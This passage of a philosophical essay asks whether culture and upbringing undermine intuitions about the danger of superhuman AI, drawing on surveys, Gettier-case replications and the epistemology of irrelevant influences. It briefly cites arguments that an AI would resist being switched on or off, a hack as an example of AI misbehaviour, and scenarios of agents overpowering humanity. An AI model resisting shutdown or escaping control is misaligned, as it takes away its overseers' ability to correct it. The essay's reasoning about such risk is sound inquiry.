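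The surveys better support the argument's second premise when it is applied to the dismissal intuition. If dismissal were common sense everywhere, most people in most countries should find the idea of AI destroying humanity absurd. But in every country Deltapoll surveyed, few people disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, people on average leaned towards agreeing that unchecked AI could pose existential threats. These questions don't measure dismissal directly, but the answers would be surprising if nearly everyone found the idea absurd.

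It is harder to say whether the danger intuition varies, because people can give different answers without disagreeing. Kelly discusses a related problem about religion. The philosopher Mark Johnston argues that the word "God" works less like an ordinary name than like a descriptive title. If so, devout people of different religions may not hold the same belief, and a poll that counts them together would exaggerate how much they agree.

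Polls about AI may exaggerate disagreement over the intuition that agents much smarter than humans would be dangerous. People who give opposite answers about whether AI threatens humanity may differ only over whether anyone will build such agents.

Many people may have no intuition about whether AI is dangerous, just as many of the Indians whom Pew interviewed had no answer even to a question about AI in daily life. Somebody who has never thought about agents much smarter than humans doesn't disagree with people who fear them. For Reid, people believe a first principle once they understand it, so those who don't yet understand it are not evidence against it.

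People also may not believe what they tell pollsters. Kelly considers, but does not accept, the suggestion that belief in God is much rarer than polls imply. Some of its proponents point out that believers often behave much as atheists do, even at funerals. Similarly, someone who says that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority and then never thinks about it again may just have agreed with a sentence that sounded serious.

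Reid would have paid more attention to conduct. He inferred from the way people live that everyone believes in a material world and in causes, and he inferred other shared beliefs from features common to all languages. But most people's conduct reveals little about either AI intuition, because few everyday decisions depend on what superhuman agents would do.

### Lessons from studies of philosophical intuitions

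One well-known report of cultural differences in an intuition has failed to replicate. In "Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions" (2001), Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at an American university a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years. Bob therefore believes that Jill drives an American car. He does not know that her Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob has good reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck.

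Most philosophers judge that Bob doesn't really know that Jill drives an American car. They call such stories Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963. The students' answers seemed to depend on their cultural background.

| Background | Students | Said Bob "really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

The result fitted a popular theory in psychology that East Asians tend to group things by similarity while Westerners attend more to causes. It also worried philosophers, who often use such judgements as evidence. But the samples were small. The margin of error on the difference between the Western and East Asian students is about

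1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74/66 + 0.57 × 0.43/23) ≈ 0.23,

or 23 percentage points. The observed gap was 31 points, so the real one could have been as small as 8.

Two attempts to repeat the finding, one by Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan and the other by Hamid Seyedsayamdost, failed in 2015. Stich, who had helped to make the finding famous, then worked with Edouard Machery and other colleagues to test people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. Their paper, "Gettier Across Cultures" (2017), helped to overturn the finding. It reports that people in all four countries had the intuition that a person can have a true and well-supported belief without having knowledge.

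Joshua Knobe, a philosopher and psychologist, has argued from a review of many experiments that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Stich and Machery replied that this conclusion is misleading because many other studies do find differences. For example, researchers have repeatedly found that American and Chinese participants differ, on average, about what a name refers to when most of what people believe about its bearer is false.

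The Gettier studies are a reason not to infer quickly that intuitions about AI vary by culture. A finding can look convincing because it fits an attractive theory about East and West, as the standard account of Japan's friendly robots does. A large sample is not enough to prevent this mistake. The main AI surveys had far more participants than the study by Weinberg and colleagues, but no clear questions about agents much smarter than humans. A better study could use the method of the Gettier experiments, giving people in several countries the same short story and checking that they understood it. The story would include agents explicitly described as much smarter than humans, without making them sound friendly or hostile.

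Cross-cultural agreement about Gettier cases does not show that people would also agree about whether AI is dangerous. People in every country constantly judge whether somebody knows something, so they have plenty of opportunity to develop similar ideas about knowledge. They have had no comparable practice with agents much smarter than themselves. They might still react alike if they judged these agents as they judge powerful strangers, but they might also think of gods, governments or computers, which could lead to very different reactions.

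### Common sense within an informed group

People who find it intuitive that AI is dangerous can reasonably suspect that most others would share that intuition if they understood the question, since no international survey has tested this properly. But they can't claim that people everywhere already agree. Those who find the idea absurd can still ask for an argument before accepting the danger, though the surveys give them little reason to think that the rest of the world finds it as absurd as they do.

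Both sides could also make the weaker claim that their intuition is common among well-informed people. Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013) offers a way to defend such a claim. He recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls their combined standards of reasoning "elite common sense" and treats it as a prior, a starting point that people should revise as they learn more. He chooses the group by signs of reliability that many people would accept, such as success in science or business, rather than by who impresses him personally, because people tend to be impressed by those who share their blind spots.

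Beckstead suggests testing an unusual view by trying to persuade reliable people of it, which is different from beating them in a debate. The world's cleverest creationist could beat an ordinary high-school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should go on believing in evolution, because many reliable people who accept it could have answered better.

Under this standard, people in AI safety can't rely only on each other's agreement. Beckstead wrote the post for LessWrong, an online forum where many readers took AI risk seriously. He warned that LessWrong and the effective altruism movement very probably had biases of their own, and that people who shared those biases were the most likely to join. If people join a group partly because they already think AI is dangerous, their agreement is weak evidence that it is.

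Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers more broadly. Their medians imply that at least half of the respondents educated in Asia, and at least half of those educated in the West, put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent or more. People who think extinction that likely don't find it too absurd to take seriously, so the dismissal intuition is evidently not common sense among these researchers, although those who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject. The danger intuition may be common sense among them, but the estimates can't show this, because they also depend on whether the researchers expect anyone to build the agents.

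Focusing on elites does not remove the differences between countries either. As a rough guide, Beckstead suggests considering the top tenth of people with "Ivy-League-equivalent educations". In China, students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities are obvious candidates, and they are mostly sceptical. If elites in Boston and Beijing disagree, someone who follows Beckstead has to combine their views and will probably start out uncertain.

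Readers raised other difficulties in comments on the LessWrong copy of *Common sense as a prior*. One asked what to conclude when respected people "mostly just giggle at a claim" and refuse to consider the reasons for it. The commenter thought the refusal must be evidence of something, but was not sure what. Another pointed out that experts often have no incentive to reveal what they really think. Several film studios chose Blu-ray over a rival format because of a copy-protection system that one analyst expected to last ten years. Someone broke it within a month after the first discs that used it were released.

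In another exchange, one commenter argued that respected experts are least reliable when a question needs philosophical reasoning and they get no quick feedback on their mistakes. The commenter gave the example of quantum mechanics, whose interpretation physicists still disagree on, and thought AI safety was an even harder case. Someone replied that little depends on how physicists interpret quantum mechanics, and that people reason more carefully when more is at stake. But experts who find AI risk absurd will not think much is at stake, so they would have little reason to take that extra care.

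## Does it matter that upbringing shaped the intuition?

Someone in Boston who finds it obvious that superhuman AI would be dangerous might have found the idea absurd if they had grown up in Beijing. Many people find this unsettling, and "you only believe that because of where you grew up" is a common way to attack an opinion. Philosophers have not settled whether the attack works. Coliva (2025) notes in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge* that the rapidly growing literature on the accidental origins of beliefs has reached no consensus on what those origins show.

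White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins by distinguishing the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. White believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both helps to cause the belief and supports it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. A childhood in Boston, however, may cause a belief about AI without supporting it.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that influenced your belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Being born in San Francisco may have shaped Elise's views on gay rights without making them any more likely to be right, but it is relevant to her belief about where she was born.

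### Cohen's twins and Cohen's university

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist home in Montreal and kept the egalitarian views he learned there. His lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction* describes identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before and can answer them. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions too. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions. He adds that people without a twin face the same problem, because they can easily imagine one.

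Cohen turned the worry into an argument:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people who hold the beliefs of their upbringing can see that their grounds are no better than those of people with other upbringings.
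4. So those beliefs are irrational.

Cohen was not sure the argument is sound. He found its premises hard to fault, but he struggled to accept its conclusion because we don't normally call thoughtful Catholics or socialists irrational. Bogardus (2013), in *The Problem Of Contingency For Religious Belief*, denies that scepticism follows from "you would have believed otherwise".

The argument does not undermine every inherited belief. Someone taught as a child that the Earth is round can admit that flat-earth parents would have taught them otherwise and remain just as confident, because the evidence for a round Earth is overwhelming. The argument becomes a problem when upbringing is the only relevant difference a person can honestly find between themselves and those who disagree.

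A person's background can influence their views on dry theoretical questions as well as on religion and politics. In 1961 Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He thought them equally good and picked Oxford because, as Vavova tells it, Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. (An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", holds because of what the words mean, while a synthetic one, such as "Tom is a bachelor", depends on what the world is like.) Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

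The dispute over AI is more like this case than like a dispute over the shape of the Earth. Plenty of people on each side know the other side's arguments, and neither side has evidence as decisive as a photograph of the Earth from space.

People in AI safety might answer that they understand the case for danger much more deeply than outsiders do. Cohen rejected a similar reply because, even if you see a deeper case for your own view than for the opposite one, you have no reason to think that your opponents don't see an equally deep case for theirs.

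### Possible error and probable error

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that such discoveries needn't trouble anyone who has good reasons for their view. If your upbringing inclined you towards the view your evidence supports, you can "count it as a piece of luck". Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnotist's methods have nothing to do with Maine.

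In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video and then read data about whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people. The data seem so compelling that you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, and that everybody who saw the cues interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They can't tell you which half you were in.

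You may have been in the lucky half. But you can't argue that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you therefore read the data correctly, because that argument relies on the belief the email gave you reason to doubt. The experimenters know that somebody might have primed them too, but they have no particular reason to think so, whereas you now have about a 50% chance of being in error.

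Vavova draws a principle from this: to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence in it accordingly, as far as you can. An independent reason is one that doesn't depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Being mistaken includes being biased, unreliable or overconfident.

Suppose Harvard and Oxford each hire a new chef, and one of them secretly puts a drug that causes false beliefs in the food. If Cohen doesn't know which university has that chef, he should become less confident in his beliefs. Suppose instead that Harvard's professors were charismatic and Oxford's were dull. Cohen could then reasonably suspect that Harvard's students had followed their teachers rather than the arguments, and he could keep his view. In reality he had no such reason to favour Oxford. He thought the universities were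 equally good, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. Vavova concludes that he had reason to suspect that he was wrong, provided the question has a right answer.

The same test works for countries. A Canadian who finds it obvious that AI is dangerous can ask whether Canada is a better place than China to learn to judge such things, leaving aside all opinions about AI. One independent reason to think so is that Canada has a free press, whereas China censors some bad news about AI. But Italy also has a free press, and in Jungherr and colleagues' survey, Italians were as doubtful about existential threats as the Chinese were. A Chinese engineer could also reply that Western film studios and newspapers make money by frightening people, which is an equally independent reason to distrust the Canadian's intuition.

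Knowing which way an influence pushes also helps people correct for it. They can lower their estimate of the danger if they suspect that films have made them too fearful, or raise it if they suspect that good news has made them too calm. Someone who has seen plenty of both may not know which way to adjust, and may only be able to become less sure.

*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief gives a person reason to investigate further but not to give up the belief. Many people who have reacted to the idea of AI catastrophe without examining it are probably in this position.

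### A principle that would undermine nearly everything

A more demanding principle would require people to lower their confidence whenever they lack independent reason to think that they are *not* mistaken. Every belief would then need independent support, even when there is no sign of error.

Hardly any belief could meet that requirement. To show that your senses are reliable without trusting them, you would need some other source of information about the world, and you would then have to show that this source was reliable too. Moore's belief that he had hands would fail the requirement, just as Cohen's socialism would. White therefore doubts the requirement, and concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to endorse our own reasoning without independent proof that it is reliable.

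Vavova thinks this concedes too much, because the more modest principle already avoids the problem. If a friend says that you might both be brains in vats, with a machine feeding you the conversation, you can dismiss the idea, or at least worry no more than you would about any other skeptical possibility. Suppose your friend then admits to having flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, but won't say how it landed. Unlike the first remark, this admission gives you evidence that something has actually gone wrong.

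The stronger principle would rule out both AI intuitions, because nobody has a record of correctly judging agents much smarter than humans. It would also rule out most of what people believe about morality or the distant future. Anyone who uses it against the other side's intuition would have to give up their own as well. On Vavova's principle, people can keep either intuition until somebody finds a specific reason to think it is unreliable.

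### Is the real problem disagreement?

White suspects that worries about upbringing have force only because other intelligent people disagree. Mogensen (2016) defends a similar view in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*. "Contingency anxiety" is the unease we feel on discovering that a belief depends on an arbitrary feature of our background. Mogensen argues that if the discovery gives us a reason to doubt the belief, it does so because of what disagreement shows.

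One difficulty is that the unease can arise when nobody disagrees. White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen knows any it did have would reject the distinction. Cohen still seems to have reason to worry. Mogensen answers that disagreement can matter even if it is "arbitrarily absent", as Klenk (2018) explains in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*. If, by chance, nobody who dismisses AI risk had ever gone into computer science, the computer scientists who fear AI would have no better grounds for their fear than they do now.

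Some philosophers argue that our moral beliefs are in doubt because we would have held different ones if humans had evolved differently. Darwin, for example, suggested that people who lived like hive bees would think it a sacred duty for sisters to kill their brothers. Klenk replies that disagreement matters only between epistemic peers, meaning people who have equally good evidence and handle it equally well, or who are equally likely to be right, and that imaginary people with such a remote history are not our peers. This reply does little to remove that doubt in the dispute over AI, where the people who disagree are alive, often well educated and able to read the same papers.

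Vavova argues that disagreement isn't the only reason to doubt a belief shaped by upbringing. If a dictator brainwashed everybody in the same way, nobody would disagree, but anybody who found out would have reason to doubt what they believed. An intuition that turned up in every country would be safe from the challenge about upbringing if only disagreement mattered, but on Vavova's view it might not be, because Hollywood could have given everyone the same fear. Dong and colleagues found only small differences in fear between countries, but that can't rule out an influence that reaches every country.

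Sometimes people disagree because their intuitions differ, and neither side has any further argument to offer. Mogensen's *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* argues that when the disagreement is about morality, both sides should suspend judgement. We trust our own moral intuitions without first checking that they are reliable, and the mere fact that an intuition is ours is no reason to trust it more than a stranger's. Mogensen leaves open whether the same holds outside ethics.

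Mogensen suggests that if two people agree about everything else in ethics but disagree on one issue, their success on other questions may be little help in deciding who is right about that one. By similar reasoning, the Turing Award that Hinton and LeCun shared is a poor guide to which of them is right about whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Influences that might track the truth

An influence on a belief does no harm if it tends to lead people to the truth. One way to check is to ask whether the influence would have been different if the truth had been different. A thermometer passes this test because it would have shown a lower number on a colder day.

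Films mostly fail the test. Thrillers need villains, and *The Terminator* would have sold as many tickets if superhuman agents were certain to be harmless. Friendly robot stories fail for the same reason, since Astro Boy would have been just as charming if such agents were certain to be deadly. State messaging also fails if officials promote AI to make the country richer and stronger, because they would have that motive either way.

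News is a partial exception. Journalists would have less to report if AI systems always did what their makers wanted, so frightening news is some evidence about the systems that exist. But editors prefer alarming stories, so readers who judge the danger by the number of headlines will overestimate it. Where censorship lets readers see only the successes, they will underestimate the danger.

Personal experience of technology is harder to assess. A woman in Shanghai who has watched new technology improve her family's life has evidence that engineers and officials can manage new machines. A man who saw a chemical spill poison his town's river also has evidence, in his case that companies cut corners. Both have learned something about how well people control technology, which is relevant to whether they will control AI. But they learned it from machines that had no goals of their own and could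 not resist control.

No one can remember a technology that wiped out humanity, because no one would be left to remember it. Every survey respondent will therefore report a lifetime in which no invention caused human extinction, whether such inventions are common or rare.

The influences behind fear and calm have similar weaknesses. Fiction and propaganda provide almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and experience provides some, mainly about ordinary technology. The surveys don't show how much each influence contributed to either intuition, so it is unclear how much these weaknesses matter.

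### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the size matters. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that most people have a certain intuition with probability 0.8 if its content is true and 0.2 if it is false. For them the intuition is a fairly good guide. But for a share c of people, their culture produces the intuition with probability 0.6 whether or not it is true. You have the intuition, you don't know which kind of person you are, and you began by thinking its content as likely to be true as false. The chance that someone like you would have the intuition is

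0.8(1 − c) + 0.6c = 0.8 − 0.2c if it is true, and

0.2(1 − c) + 0.6c = 0.2 + 0.4c if it is false.

From even odds, your confidence should be the figure for "true" divided by the sum of the two:

confidence = (0.8 − 0.2c) / (1 + 0.2c).

Suppose someone presents a valid argument against your intuition. It has three independent premises, and you give each a probability of 0.9. The chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A Moorean shift against one of those premises makes sense only if your confidence in the intuition is higher than that.

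| Share c | Chance of having the intuition if it is true | If it is false | Confidence | Moorean shift against 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Succeeds |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | Fails |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | Fails |

If culture alone determines the intuition for more than about a fifth of people (c ≈ 0.2), the intuition is no longer strong enough to overturn the argument.

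Even the successful shift leaves plenty of doubt. You can't keep a confidence of 0.80 in the intuition and 0.73 in premises that contradict it, because the two add up to more than 1. If you treat them as independent pieces of evidence and then exclude the impossible case in which both are right, the intuition ends up with a probability of

(0.80 × 0.27) / (1 − 0.80 × 0.73) ≈ 0.52.

The same calculation gives 0.32 when c is 0.5 and 0.23 when c is 0.9. So a person whose intuition was not shaped by culture may reject the argument, but should be only slightly more than 50% confident in doing so.

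With the same probabilities, the calculation gives the same result for either intuition. If the intuition is that agents much smarter than humans would be dangerous, the opposing premises might be that such agents will have only the goals engineers give them, that testing will reveal any dangerous goals, and that people can switch off any dangerous agent that gets through testing. If the intuition is that AI overpowering humanity is absurd, the opposing premises might be that people will build agents much smarter than humans, that the agents' goals will conflict with ours, and that we won't be able to stop them.

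People whose intuition goes against their surroundings have more reason to trust it. Suppose that c is 0.5, but that the culture discourages the intuition, producing it with probability only 0.1 either way. Someone who has it anyway probably didn't get it from their culture, and the same method gives a confidence of 0.75, just enough for the shift. This would apply equally to a student in Beijing who finds AI frightening despite years of good news about it and to an American who grew up on *The Terminator* and finds the idea of dangerous AI silly.

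The model rests on a generous assumption about intuitions, that people whom culture doesn't mislead are right four times out of five. If their intuitions were no better than chance, confidence would be 0.5 whatever the value of c.

### Relying on arguments and evidence instead

People can argue that AI is dangerous without relying on intuition. They can cite Stuart Russell's argument that a machine would have reason to stay switched on, and the way AI systems behave, as in the Hugging Face hack. If the argument is good and the behaviour is typical, it doesn't matter that some people who find them convincing grew up watching frightening films.

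Sceptics can argue the same way, using LeCun's replies about self-preservation and the hack. They can add that AI systems do much everyday work without trying to escape anyone's control. If these points are right, it doesn't matter that some people who accept them grew up with Astro Boy or live where the state praises AI.

Culture matters less here because people from different places can check the same grounds. In the model, c affects only the weight of the intuition, not the probability of the three premises. An engineer in Shenzhen and another in San Francisco can give an AI agent the same task, try to switch it off, and compare the results. The more of the dispute they can settle this way, the closer both sides are to someone who learned as a child that the Earth is round and later saw the evidence.

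Arguments don't entirely remove the influence of upbringing. The philosophers at Oxford and Harvard had the same arguments and still split along university lines, presumably because different premises struck them as plausible. Small differences in plausibility add up. If one person's surroundings lead them to give each of three independent premises a probability of 0.9, and someone elsewhere gives each 0.8, their joint probabilities will be 0.73 and 0.51. The risk that upbringing will affect the conclusion is greatest when the premises are about agents that don't exist yet, because no engineer can test those premises directly and people may judge them by the same intuition they were trying to do without.

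Relying on arguments also has a drawback. A person who no longer treats the intuition as evidence can't use it for a Moorean shift. They have to say which premise of the other side's argument is false and why.
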